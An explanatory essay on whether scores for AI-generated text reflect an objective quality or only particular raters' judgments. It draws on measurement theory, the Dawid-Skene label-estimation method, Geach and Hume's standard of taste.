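# Whether generated text has an objective quality score or only the judgments of particular raters

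## What a quality score claims

A quality score is a number, label or ranking that expresses how good a piece of writing is. Developers of language models use these scores to compare models and train new ones. Some of the scores come from people and the rest from language models.

Suppose a model summarises a report on a drug trial. One reader gives the summary 8 out of 10, another gives it 4, and a language model acting as a judge gives it 7. To call any of these scores correct, we need a standard to compare it with. The judge's score is the closest to the readers' average of 6, but this counts in its favour only if a correct score should match that average, and we can't tell from the three scores whether it should.

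Trained raters disagree too. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalyses the scores that 15 trained raters gave to summaries of news articles for a 2020 OpenAI study. The raters used 7-point scales for content coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality, and at least two of them scored the same summary in 371 cases. They were compared using weighted kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, and which penalises wide gaps more than narrow ones. Kappa was 0.47 for overall quality, 0.50 for factual accuracy and only 0.31 for coherence. These figures make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was, because most raters gave mainly high scores. When nearly every summary gets a 7, raters often agree by chance, which lowers kappa. On factual accuracy,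 the two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time.

### How people and models score text

A rater is any person or model that scores a text, labels it, or prefers it to another. An automated judge is a language model prompted or trained to do this. Using a model this way is called "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge receives a question, one or more answers, and instructions for rating them.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two typical prompts for a judge. With the first, the judge writes an analysis and then gives a single integer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. With the second, the judge picks the better of two answers based on helpfulness, accuracy and depth of explanation. The criteria differ, although both prompts look like requests for overall quality: the first includes clarity where the second includes depth. A perfectly consistent judge could therefore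 give the plainer answer the higher number and still prefer the denser one in a direct comparison. The judge also has to decide how much each quality should weigh, because neither prompt specifies this.

In comparative judgment, a rater chooses between two texts and doesn't have to decide what a score of 7 means. But RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* points out that sometimes there is no second answer to compare, and sometimes the user needs a finer scale to see how responses differ in quality.

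Many evaluators therefore write a rubric, a list of criteria with points or described levels for each. One criterion might be whether a letter to a patient states the dose of each drug. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats rubric scoring as a multiple-choice question in which the judge picks the level that best fits the text. In its experiments with six automated judges and four datasets, a level's position in the list influenced the choice, and the effect differed between models. A text's score can thus depend partly on the order in which the levels are listed.

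*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls human grading the "gold standard" and advises developers to calibrate model judges against it. In the drug-trial case, this means calibrating the judge that gave the 7 against the human raters who gave the 8 and the 4.

### Three senses of "objective"

People often defend a score by calling it objective, but Douglas (2013), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, distinguishes eight senses of the word and argues that none reduces to another. Two of these senses matter for scoring text. A result has concordant objectivity when competent observers, judging independently, agree on it. It has procedural objectivity when the procedure gives the same result whoever carries it out, as when clerks mark a multiple-choice test with a key. In a third, older sense, a claim is objective if it is true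 regardless of what anyone thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* illustrates this sense with a room that feels hot to one person and cold to another, although its temperature is the same for both.

A score can be true even when raters disagree and have followed no procedure. Suppose the drug-trial summary had a limit of 200 words, and two readers judged its length at a glance. One gives the point for length and the other withholds it. The summary has 212 words, so the second reader is right, although neither counted. The same applies to more serious questions in medicine. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) cites a kappa of 0.29 for raters looking for ischemia, a shortage of blood supply, in recordings of brain activity. Whether the patient has ischemia does not depend on what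 the raters think. Low agreement alone therefore does not prove that a question has no answer.

Raters can also agree and be wrong. Five doctors who read the summary without the trial report could all give it full marks for accuracy, even though it swaps the results of the drug and the placebo. Douglas calls this danger a "group illusion" and adds that observers who share values may all overlook the same thing. She also thinks agreement is more impressive when no rules forced it, since the observers had more chances to differ.

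ROUGE, a program from 2004, is objective only in its procedure. It counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, and anyone who runs it with the same settings on the same texts gets the same number. If the reference reads "the drug did not lower mortality" and the new summary reads "the drug did lower mortality", five of the six reference words match but the meaning is the opposite. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) notes that metrics of this type often miss factual consistency, organisation and whether a text follows instructions. ROUGE measures overlap accurately, but as a score of quality its number is neither true nor one that competent readers would endorse.

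Douglas deliberately leaves mind-independent truth off her list, because nobody can check whether a piece of knowledge is independent of every knower. The word limit shows that a measure can depend on minds without being a matter of opinion. Words exist only because people speak languages, but a text's word count doesn't depend on what anyone thinks it is.

In *The Construction of Social Reality*, the philosopher Searle (1995) distinguishes two questions. The first is whether a thing depends on minds for its existence, as pains do and mountains do not. The second is whether people can settle a statement as fact, or whether its truth depends on the attitudes of those who make and hear it. Searle treats it as a matter of fact that Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam in 1632 and as a matter of attitude whether Rembrandt was a better artist than Rubens, although he allows degrees between the two. The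 answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other. "I have a pain in my back" reports a fact about something that exists only in a mind, while "Everest is more beautiful than Whitney" expresses an attitude to two mountains. Similarly, an object is a screwdriver only because people make and use it as one, but anyone who denies that it is a screwdriver is mistaken.

Text quality almost certainly depends on minds for its existence, since a summary is good or bad only for readers with purposes. This alone does not make a score mere opinion. Searle gives two examples of statements that depend on human interests: that earthquakes are bad for property values, and that the moon is beautiful tonight. Only the statement about earthquakes is a matter of fact. "This summary is good for a nurse who must give the right dose" resembles that statement. "This summary is good" is harder to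 classify because it names no reader or purpose, and most of the dispute about quality scores is over how to classify it.

### The parts of a rating

Whatever quality turns out to be, a rating mixes the text with the rater. A simple model separates the ingredients by adding four parts:

rating = quality of the text + severity of the rater + the rater's own stable view of this text + chance

In symbols, for rater *i*, text *j* and occasion *t*:

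Rᵢⱼₜ = qⱼ + sᵢ + vᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₜ

The quality q depends only on the text, and severity s depends only on the rater and is negative for a harsh one. The rater-specific judgment v depends on both. For example, a reader who dislikes technical vocabulary marks this summary down and would do so again next month. Chance e covers whatever changes from one occasion to the next, such as fatigue or a distraction.

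A severe rater, one who scores everything low, may think poorly of everything or may just avoid the top of the scale. For this reason, *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, a study of first impressions, does not treat differences in raters' overall scoring levels as differences in taste.

The larger dispute concerns v. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) sets out a similar model for training-data labels, with an extra term for items that are hard for everybody. It illustrates a stable view with the sentence "You're being ridiculous." One rater labels it offensive on two occasions, another labels it inoffensive on both, and each stands by the label on review. Chew and colleagues allow that each rater may have their own truth here. In *Noise* (2021), Sibony, Sunstein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman call the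 same component "pattern noise" and count it as error. Their main example is criminal sentencing, where a defendant's years in prison should not depend on which judge hears the case. They grant that pattern noise reflects people's values and tastes, and they think it is often the largest source of noise.

The equation alone does not determine q, because a statistician could move points from q to v without changing any rating. The usual remedy is to require that the v terms for each text average to zero across raters, which makes q an average over raters by definition. Measurement theorists call the average over a stated population of raters the universe score. The equation cannot show that q is more than an average, so that claim needs a separate argument.

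Two standard terms for judging a set of scores depend on these choices. The first, reliability, is how far the scores would repeat if the same or other raters scored the texts again. Classical test theory defines it as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. A true score is the observed score with the error removed, so reliability depends on what one counts as error. A rater's harshness doesn't affect the ranking if that rater scores every text, but it can cause a text that needs a 6 to fail. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) therefore reports two reliability coefficients for the average of seven language models' scores. One ignores differences in how high the models generally score, and the other counts those differences as error.

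Validity is whether scores reflect the construct, the property they are supposed to measure. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn that consistent raters can still be inaccurate if their judgments don't reflect the construct. An automated judge that rewarded only length would be highly reliable but worthless as a measure of clarity.

### Four texts and three raters

A small table shows how the parts of the model behave. Three raters score four texts from 0 to 10.

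| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Rater B | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Rater C | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Mean | 5.33 | 4.67 | 4.00 | 3.33 |

A and B differ only in severity. B scores every text two points lower than A, so both would pick the same text from any pair. C would pick the other text in all six pairs. Comparative judgment removes differences in severity from the data, but not C's disagreement with A and B.

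The means put the texts in the order that A and B prefer. A reader who saw only the bottom row would think Text 1 was the best and would not know that one of the three raters thought it the worst. C's disagreement shows only in the narrower range of the means, which span two points while each rater's scores span six. The order is also fragile, because if a fourth rater scored as C does, all four texts would average exactly 4.5.

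The weakness shows up when the variation is divided in the standard way, which *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) applies to ratings of language-model responses. Differences between the texts' mean scores account for about 9% of the variation in the twelve scores, differences in the raters' general levels account for 15%, and the remaining three quarters is residual. The estimated reliability of the ranking is a perfect 1 for raters A and B alone but drops to zero when C is added, even though the means still put the texts in a tidy order.

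That residual combines v and e, which can't be separated with only one rating per rater and text. The residual for automated judges in *Same Text, Different Numbers* likewise combines random noise with each model's way of reading particular texts. Repeated ratings separate the two. If C rates the texts again a month later and still gives 2, 4, 6, 8, the reversal is C's stable view. If C now gives 7, 3, 6, 4, much of it was chance. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* used this method on judgments of how dominant a face looks. Raters' scores correlated at 0.62 with their own earlier scores and at only 0.37 with other people's, so a good part of the disagreement was lasting private taste.

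Repeated scoring can show that a rater is consistent, but not why the rater gave those scores. For example, each of C's scores is 10 minus A's. C may value different things in a text or may have taken 10 to mean "worst", and the scores could be equally consistent in either case. Someone would have to ask C for reasons to find out which explanation is right.

There are four main views of what a correct score would be, for these texts or for the drug-trial summary. The first is that the text has a quality of its own, which the 8, the 4 and the 7 measure with more or less error. The second is that a specified group of judges sets the score, so a number can be right for cardiologists and wrong for patients. The third, more sceptical view is that there are only the judgments of particular raters. The 8 and the 4 can then both be correct reports of what two people think, and their average describes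 neither person's opinion. The fourth is that only precise questions, such as whether the summary states the dose, have correct answers, and any overall score is a tally whose weights somebody chose.

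## The view that text has a quality which raters measure with error

A realist about text quality thinks the drug-trial summary has a certain quality whether or not anyone scores it, much as a patient has a temperature. On this view, using more readers, or more careful ones, should bring the average score closer to the correct one.

This view needs an account of what makes a rater's score a measurement of quality. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives such an account for psychological tests. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions because temperature exists and a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand. For a rater's score of a generated summary, the conditions are that the summary has a quality and that a better summary would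 have scored higher because it was better.

Suppose that the good summaries in some collection happen to be long, and that an automated judge gives longer summaries higher scores. Its scores will correlate with quality, perhaps strongly, but the judge is not a valid measure of quality because length, not quality, causes them. Borsboom and colleagues complain that validity theory had concentrated on correlations and neglected such causal questions.

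A score can also fail because the attribute it is supposed to measure doesn't exist. *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (2022) separates the validity of a measure from the legitimacy of the construct. A judge may measure clarity poorly even though clarity is real. But if "overall quality" is not one attribute, no judge, however good, can measure it.

### Two meanings of "true score"

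The idea that marks contain error came from astronomy. Astronomers who measured a planet's position several times got different answers and took the average, assuming that accidental errors in opposite directions cancel out. In *Problems in Probabilities* (1890), the economist Edgeworth applied this reasoning to examinations. He defined the true mark of a piece of work as the mean of the marks that an indefinite number of equally competent examiners would give it.

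Edgeworth thought the step from physical quantities to intellectual merit "rather abrupt", so he tried some cases in between. He asked 96 people to guess his weight, and their average guess of 10 stone 11 pounds (151 pounds) was correct. He also asked 80 people how many five-pound notes weigh as much as a sovereign, a gold coin. The right answer was 6, but their answers centred near 50.

Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions but leaves any error that most people share. Edgeworth could tell which kind of error affected guesses of his weight and guesses about banknotes because he could look up the answers. He had no answers to look up for the 400 English compositions that two examiners had marked. The typical gap between their marks (the square root of the mean squared difference) was 28% of the average mark, even after he subtracted the constant difference in severity.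 For geometry and history papers it was 15%. The average mark from a thousand examiners would be stable for the compositions too, but nobody could tell whether it was close to their true quality or contained an error that most examiners shared.

Later writers distinguished two things that Edgeworth's "true mark" runs together. The platonic true score is the value that the text really has on the attribute. Lord and Novick, whose 1968 textbook gave classical test theory its standard form, defined the true score instead as the expected value of the observed score. For a text *j* with observed score X:

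τⱼ = E(Xⱼ), and error = Xⱼ − τⱼ

The expectation is an average over imagined repetitions in which the person remembers nothing of earlier ones. Lord and Novick borrowed the example of a Mr Brown, who is asked the same question about the United Nations again and again and has his brain washed each time. This is impossible with people but routine with an automated judge, because a developer can send it the same summary a thousand times in separate requests, with no memory carried between them.

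The two definitions give different scores even on simple factual questions. Suppose a reader checks letters for wrong doses, scoring 1 for a faulty letter and 0 for a sound one. She gives a 1 to 80% of the faulty letters and 30% of the sound ones. The platonic true score of a faulty letter is 1, but its expected score is 0.8. For a sound letter, the figures are 0 and 0.3.

If we measure her errors from the platonic values, they average −0.2 on faulty letters and +0.3 on sound ones. The errors therefore depend on the true value, which classical test theory rules out. Klein and Cleary raised this difficulty in 1967. To settle the dispute that followed, Joreskog, Linn and Werts (1971), in *A Congeneric Model for Platonic True Scores*, built a model in which true scores take only two values, yet the errors average zero and don't correlate with them. In the example of the letters, setting the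 two values to 0.8 and 0.3 gives this result, but the values then represent how often this reader would flag a letter rather than whether it is faulty.

Under Lord and Novick's definition, every scoring procedure also produces true scores, even an arbitrary one. For example, the number of commas in a summary multiplied by a reader's guess at the author's age has an expected value. This score may even be highly reliable if the summaries differ a lot in how many commas they contain. The astronomers assumed that errors average zero, and the banknotes show how such an assumption can fail. When the true score is defined as the expected score, errors average zero by definition, so no data can contradict the claim that they do. A realist therefore can't use a summary's true score of 5.9, in this sense, as evidence that the summary has a quality of 5.9.

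### Estimating a hidden correct label

Machine learning researchers adopted the realist view but changed what the true value belongs to. In a psychological test it belongs to the person who answers, whereas in data labelling, as Chew and colleagues point out, it belongs to the item. In their example, two annotators label the claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures. One answers "true" on two occasions and the other answers "false" both times. The claim is true, and the annotators disagree consistently only because one knows more medicine than the other.

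The simplest way to estimate the hidden value is to take a majority vote among raters. Developers often use the result as the gold label, the rating they treat as correct. If three raters are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the question is misleading and each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than a single rater. A majority vote also gives a careless rater the same weight as an expert.

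Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to weigh raters without an answer key. They studied errors in patient records, where the patient's true response is unknown. Their method gives each rater a table of error rates, which lists how likely that rater is to give each answer for each possible correct label. The user guide for Stan, a programming language for statistics, explains that the method works equally well if some of the "raters" are diagnostic tests.

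The correct labels and the raters' error rates are both unknown, but either would be easy to estimate from the other. The method therefore starts with a rough guess at the labels, such as the majority vote. It then counts each rater's mistakes against those labels to estimate the error rates, uses the error rates to work out which labels best explain the answers, and repeats the two steps. Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a software version of the method, describes both steps.

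Suppose Ines, Joel and Kim check summaries for factual errors. At some point in the calculation, the estimates are that half of all summaries are faulty, that Ines flags 95% of faulty summaries and 5% of sound ones, and that Joel and Kim each flag 60% of faulty summaries and 40% of sound ones. Ines flags the drug-trial summary, and Joel and Kim pass it.

The expectation step calculates the probability of each label. A faulty summary would produce these three answers with probability 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152, and a sound one with probability 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. Since faulty and sound summaries are equally common, the probability that this summary is faulty is 0.152 ÷ 0.170, or 89%, although a majority vote would have passed it.

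The maximisation step takes these probabilities as given and re-estimates the error rates. The summary now counts as 0.89 of a faulty one and 0.11 of a sound one. Ines's record gains 0.89 of an error caught and 0.11 of a false alarm, while Joel and Kim each gain 0.89 of an error missed. Adding up these fractions over all the summaries gives new error rates and a new estimate of how many summaries are faulty. The two steps alternate until the estimates converge, a procedure Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure".

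The method assumes that, once the correct label is fixed, raters make their mistakes independently, so agreement between them can come only from the label. If Joel and Kim learned from the same misleading textbook and always give the same answer, the best-fitting solution treats both of them as infallible and counts every disagreement as Ines's mistake. The answers also don't determine which group of summaries is faulty, because swapping the two labels throughout and changing the error rates to match gives an equally good fit. Starting from the majority vote usually selects the version in which most raters are mostly right.

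These problems are practical for factual errors, because someone can check the trial report. They are more serious for matters of taste. If raters are asked whether each summary is charming and split into two camps with opposite preferences, the method will still produce "correct" labels that match one camp's verdicts, and high error rates for the other camp. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a consistent reading of models with hidden variables requires realism about those variables. Treating the labels as correct answers assumes that correct answers exist, so the labels are not evidence that they do.

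### Corrections, garbled texts and scores that rise together

The way people revise their own scores is better evidence for realism. Suppose the reader who gave the summary an 8 learns that it swaps the results of the drug and the placebo. She lowers her score to 3 and calls the 8 a mistake. If she had only been reporting that she liked the summary, she would have nothing to correct. A diner who learns what was in a soup he enjoyed may never order it again, but he was not mistaken when he said he enjoyed it.

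Corrections of this kind suggest that raters think their scores should fit the text, but they don't show that all raters apply the same standard. A reader who cares more about prose might go from 8 to 6 on hearing of the same swap, and both readers would have corrected an error by their own standards. Realism would gain support if raters who had seen all the same errors ended up with similar scores. If their revised scores remain as far apart as before, the corrections fit private standards just as well. Some raters also change their minds only out of deference to whoever pointed out the problem.

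Another argument starts from extreme cases. If someone shuffles the words within each sentence of a well-edited summary, nearly everyone will rank the original above the shuffled version. Only the text has changed, so the text must account for the difference. This comes close to the causal condition that Borsboom and colleagues set, and it is a good argument against the view that scores reflect only the rater.

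A high correlation between raters does little to show that a single quality orders all texts. Suppose two raters score six summaries, three of them garbled. Both give each garbled summary a 1. One rater gives the three good summaries 7, 8 and 9, and the other gives them 9, 8 and 7. Their scores correlate at 0.95, although they disagree about how to rank every pair of good summaries. Without the garbled ones, the correlation is −1. Developers usually need a judge to rank competent summaries, and agreement about garbled text is no evidence that it can.

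In *A Statistical Study of Literary Merit* (1907), the psychologist Wells had 20 judges, most of them graduate students of English, rank ten leading American authors on general merit and on ten qualities such as charm and clearness. Across the qualities, the judges disagreed least about the authors at the top and bottom of the ranking. This is partly because a judge can misplace an author at either end in only one direction, though Wells doubted that this explained the whole effect.

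On general merit, the three middle authors were clearly separated from one another, while Hawthorne and Poe at the top were practically level. Most authors' rankings also clustered around one position, as expected if judges measure one quality with error. But William Cullen Bryant's rankings fell into two groups, too far apart for chance to be a likely explanation. Someone suggested to Wells that judges from New England had ranked Bryant higher. If that is right, his average position lies between two standards and may represent neither.

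Realists also cite correlations between ratings on different dimensions. If summaries that score well for coverage also tend to score well for coherence and accuracy, one underlying quality may explain all three scores. Psychologists use similar reasoning when they infer a general ability from scores on different mental tests.

The halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the score on every dimension, could produce the same pattern. If quality plays no part, and each score is the rater's general liking for the text plus an independent error with the same variance, any two dimensions will correlate at 0.5. Averaging over many raters cancels individual preferences but not shared ones, such as a preference for long summaries. Telling the explanations apart requires changing one property of the text while holding the rest constant, a kind of test that becomes important with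 automated judges. For instance, a researcher could swap two figures and check whether the style scores also fall.

Wells's judges ranked the same author differently on different qualities. They put Poe first for euphony and originality and last for wholesomeness, and they put Emerson first for force and last for clearness. Yet they disagreed less about general merit than about the separate qualities, and Wells concluded that we are "more accurate in our opinions than in our reasons for them". He had measured agreement rather than accuracy, though a realist might still take the result as a sign that people perceive merit directly and only then look for reasons. Students of English may well have learned the same reputations from the same courses, and a reputation attaches more readily to an author as a whole than to a single quality such as his sense of proportion.

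### Good as a discharge letter

Realism about text quality is easier to defend without the claim that texts are simply good or bad. In *Good and Evil* (1956), the philosopher Geach distinguishes two kinds of adjective. A red book is a book and, separately, is red. "Big" can't be separated from its noun in this way, because a big flea is still a small animal. Geach's test is whether two people could each establish one part of the description. If you can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together you know that it is a red car. You couldn't learn that something is a good car by having one person establish that it is good and another that it is a car. Geach concludes that "good" always needs a noun, whether spoken or understood.

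He adds that "thing" is too empty a noun to supply a standard, and "text" is hardly better. "Discharge letter" is much more helpful. A hospital sends one to a patient's own doctor when the patient goes home, and anyone who knows this can work out most of what a good one contains: which drugs have changed, the new doses, and what to check and when. The drug-trial summary might be a good briefing for a nurse and a poor digest for a statistician, without contradiction.

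Good knives and good stomachs have different features, but Geach denies that this makes goodness a matter of opinion. He compares "good" to "the square of". Squaring 2 doubles it and squaring 3 trebles it, yet each number has exactly one square. Likewise, once we know what kind of thing we are judging, what counts as a good one "does not depend upon people's tastes". Someone who understands cricket but cares nothing for it can describe a good batting wicket.

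In the model that splits a rating into four parts, this means giving quality a second index, so that qⱼₚ is the quality of text *j* for purpose *p*. For a given text, this quality can vary with the purpose but not with the rater. Suppose the reader who gave the summary 8 had a nurse in mind and the reader who gave it 4 had a statistician in mind. Their difference would look like rater-specific judgment, and repeated scoring would confirm that it was stable. But they would have answered different questions, perhaps both correctly. If so, instructions that name the purpose should shrink the gap.

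A fixed purpose also gives the realist something to check raters against, as Edgeworth could check the guesses of his weight. A hospital could send out two styles of discharge letter and count how often doctors prescribe a wrong dose after reading each. If every rater preferred the style that led to more mistakes, they would all be wrong about which letters are better for prescribing. The realist's case is strongest here because the standard is what happens to patients, which raters only predict.

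Even a clear purpose leaves some choices open. One letter may list every dose but mention an allergy only on its third page, while another is short and clear but omits a minor drug. To rank them by their consequences, someone must decide how much a rash matters compared with an hour of a doctor's time. A text can also be judged on more than how well it serves as a thing of its kind. Geach accepts that a man can be a good burglar, and by the same reasoning a letter that cheats pensioners out of their savings may be a good scam letter. His critics reply that something can be excellent of its kind and still be bad.

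For other kinds of writing, knowing what the noun means is less help in judging quality. Geach says that someone who doesn't know what a hygrometer is for doesn't really know what the word means, but nobody could say the same of "short story". A story has no agreed task whose failures we could count, so a realist about stories needs some other check on raters. The traditional candidate is the verdict of especially qualified critics, such as Hume's "true judges". It is then hard to say what a story's merit is apart from what such critics would find in it. Wells was content to drop the distinction between merit and its recognition. He wrote that merit nobody recognises is probably "not merit at all in any legitimate sense of the term".

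## The view that a specified group of judges sets the score

If merit that nobody recognises is not merit, as Wells thought, then good judges decide how good a text is rather than just detecting it. On this view, the drug-trial summary has no correct score until someone specifies whose score they mean, such as cardiologists' or patients'. After that, a score is correct only if it matches what the group would say.

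### Hume's true judges

The philosopher David Hume gave this view its classic form in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He wrote the essay in some haste. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, he had withdrawn two essays from a planned volume, and his publisher told him the rest was too slim to print.

Hume grants that beauty belongs to the sentiment and is not a quality of the object, but he denies that all tastes are therefore equal. The argument for equality is that a sentiment, such as the pleasure someone takes in a poem, refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand different sentiments about one poem may all be right. An opinion does refer to something beyond itself, so only one of a thousand different opinions on a subject can be true. Hume replies that ranking John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, level with Milton would seem as absurd as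 calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. He says people accept the equality of tastes only when the works are close in merit.

This resembles the argument from garbled summaries and has the same limit, because agreement about Ogilby and Milton is little help in ranking two good poets. Hume thought it just as absurd to put John Bunyan level with the essayist Joseph Addison. *The Pilgrim's Progress* has since become a classic, and many critics would now rank Bunyan higher, so whether a comparison seems absurd may also depend on the period.

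Hume compares beauty to colour to explain how one sentiment can be better than another. Even if colour exists only in the senses, we call the colour that a healthy person sees in daylight an object's true colour, and we don't consult someone with jaundice. Similarly, if people with sound faculties mostly respond to a poem in the same way, their response can serve as the standard. Hume thinks most people's faculties fall short in some respect when they judge literature.

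He illustrates the point with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of highly regarded wine. Both call it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

The key proves that both men tasted something that was really in the wine. Each also missed what the other noticed, which is a reason to prefer a joint verdict to a single expert's. Reviewers of the drug-trial summary could earn trust in the same way. If one complains that it omits the baseline risk and another that it omits the patients who dropped out, anyone can check the trial report and see that both are right. But the key does not prove that a trace of iron makes wine worse. Hume bases that judgment on how people respond to the taste, and he thinks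 they respond alike because human beings share much the same constitution.

Hume's "true judge" has five traits. Delicacy is the ability to notice every ingredient of a work, however small. Practice improves delicacy and includes rereading a work, because a first reading is hurried and confused. Comparison between works teaches a judge how much praise each deserves. Freedom from prejudice means taking the position of the audience the writer addressed, whatever one's own loyalties. Good sense lets the judge see how the parts of a work fit together and whether it serves its purpose, which for history is to instruct and for oratory to persuade. Hume thinks such judges are rare and calls their joint verdict "the true standard of taste and beauty".

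Someone hiring raters could use this list. A person who has read only three discharge letters, all in a hurry, lacks practice and comparison. A specialist who marks down a patient leaflet for leaving out technical terms has not judged it from the patient's position.

Hume thinks even true judges will differ, blamelessly, because of their temperaments and the customs of their time and country. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and some people prefer concise prose while others prefer ornate prose. Readers also respond more readily to characters whose customs resemble their own. Hume says we look in vain for a standard to settle these differences.

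He expects such differences to affect only the degree of praise. But for generated text the degree is often what matters. Two competent summaries of the drug trial may differ mainly in how much detail they give, and Hume leaves that kind of choice to temperament. His standard would then rule out the garbled summary and the misleading one but would not rank the two that a developer wants to compare. Someone must also decide which disagreements are blameless and which come from prejudice, a difficulty that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts near the centre of Hume's problem.

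### The charge of circularity

The most common objection is that Hume argues in a circle. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, quotes the philosopher Peter Kivy's version, in which good works are the ones that good critics approve, good critics are the ones with the five traits, and critics with the five traits are the ones who approve good works. If so, we can't find the critics without first knowing which works are good, which is what we needed the critics to tell us.

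We can test critics for good sense and freedom from prejudice outside the arts, but delicacy is harder to test for. A delicate critic notices the features that are fit to please or displease, and we seem to need delicate critics to tell us which features those are.

Windsor replies that Hume has an independent way to identify good works, the test of time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later. Local fashion and envy can't explain approval that has lasted so long and spread so far, and nobody has to pick out the true judges to observe it. We can draw general rules about what pleases from works that pass the test, and these rules play the part of the key in the cask. Windsor imagines two visitors to the National Gallery arguing over Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*. One points out that a disciple's receding hand is too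 large. If the other accepts the rule about proportion, agrees that it applies to this painting and admits to having missed the hand, that is evidence that the first visitor has more delicate taste. It is not proof, because the same proportions might not be a fault in a cubist painting.

This answers the charge of circularity, but the test of time also has faults. Windsor acknowledges that Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and regained it only in the early twentieth. The philosopher James Noxon doubted that works survive without the help of the people who care most about art. Windsor answers that these people have no special authority, because a masterpiece needs everyone's consent. But they may still decide which works later readers get to judge, since nobody can admire a poem that was never copied.

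The greater difficulty for generated text is that it has had little time to earn a reputation. Homer has been read for more than two thousand years, while a discharge letter may have only one reader. An evaluator could choose raters by how well they judge older texts with secure reputations, then have them judge new ones. This would work only if the features that made the old texts good also make the new ones good.

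*Hume's Aesthetic Standard* (Galgut, 2012) compares Hume's critics to judges in certain common-law traditions. According to Windsor, Galgut holds that the critics' verdicts largely constitute the rules of art. Windsor objects that critics can't both create the rules and qualify as critics by following them. Courts avoid this problem because judges take office by appointment, whether or not they rule well. An organisation can give a panel of raters the same kind of authority by appointing it, but the panel's standing then comes from the appointment and not from its members' taste.

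Kivy also worried that saying a critic has "good sense" partly describes the critic and partly expresses approval, so the disputed value judgment may have moved from the poem to the critic. Hume answers that everyone values these traits, but that is less obvious than he thought. Windsor notes that some dance music may be best appreciated while intoxicated, and that a critic may need courage, which is not on Hume's list, to defend a work against prevailing prejudice. The right traits may therefore depend on the kind of work, much as Geach held that what makes something good depends on the noun that "good" modifies.

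### Why anyone else should care

The philosopher Jerrold Levinson, who defends a version of Hume's view, thinks the real problem would remain even if we could identify the true judges. We would still have to explain why someone who enjoys what they already read should care that a panel of highly trained people would enjoy something else.

*Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle, 2013) summarises Levinson's answer, which starts from the masterpieces that have stood the test of time. Ideal critics are people who can fully appreciate these works. The value of any other work lies in its capacity to give such critics experiences that are rewarding in themselves. Other people can therefore use the critics' preferences to find better experiences, and anyone who wants those experiences has a reason to train their own taste towards that of the critics.

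Riggle distinguishes between critics who track a value and critics whose preferences constitute it, and reports that Levinson prefers tracking. If critics track value, their verdicts are good advice, and a text can have value before anyone has rated it, because a poem in a drawer already has the capacity to reward an ideal critic. Critics who track value can make mistakes, but if the group's verdict constitutes the value, the group as a whole cannot be mistaken.

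Levinson raised a difficulty for his own position. If all ideal critics have the same preferences, anyone who becomes one loses what is distinctive in their taste. He replied that critics can still choose freely among works they consider equally good and can experience the same work differently. Riggle doubts that these differences make their tastes distinct, but he also doubts that this difficulty threatens the ideal. A person may have a practical reason to believe something false, but true belief is still the ideal. Similarly, a person may have good reasons to keep an unusual taste even if another taste is better.

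The reply works best for readers who have the time and desire to improve. A nurse who reads one trial summary before her shift has little reason to care what she would prefer after years of study. If experts score a dense summary higher but she gives the wrong dose after reading it, their training doesn't make it the better summary for her.

### The average of competent examiners

Statisticians defined the correct score in a similar way but required less of the judges. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, credit Edgeworth with what may be the first discussion of how measurement error affects test scores. In "The Statistics of Examinations" (1888), Edgeworth estimated how much a candidate's result depends on which of several equally competent examiners happens to mark the paper. The "true mark" is in effect the average of such examiners' judgments.

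In one of his examples, 28 highly competent examiners marked a piece of Latin prose for the Indian Civil Service. Converted to a scale of 100, their average was 80, and two examiners typically differed by 16 marks. A single examiner was typically about 11 marks from the average (16 divided by √2). If the 28 were a fair sample of competent examiners, their average would typically be within about 2 marks of the true mark.

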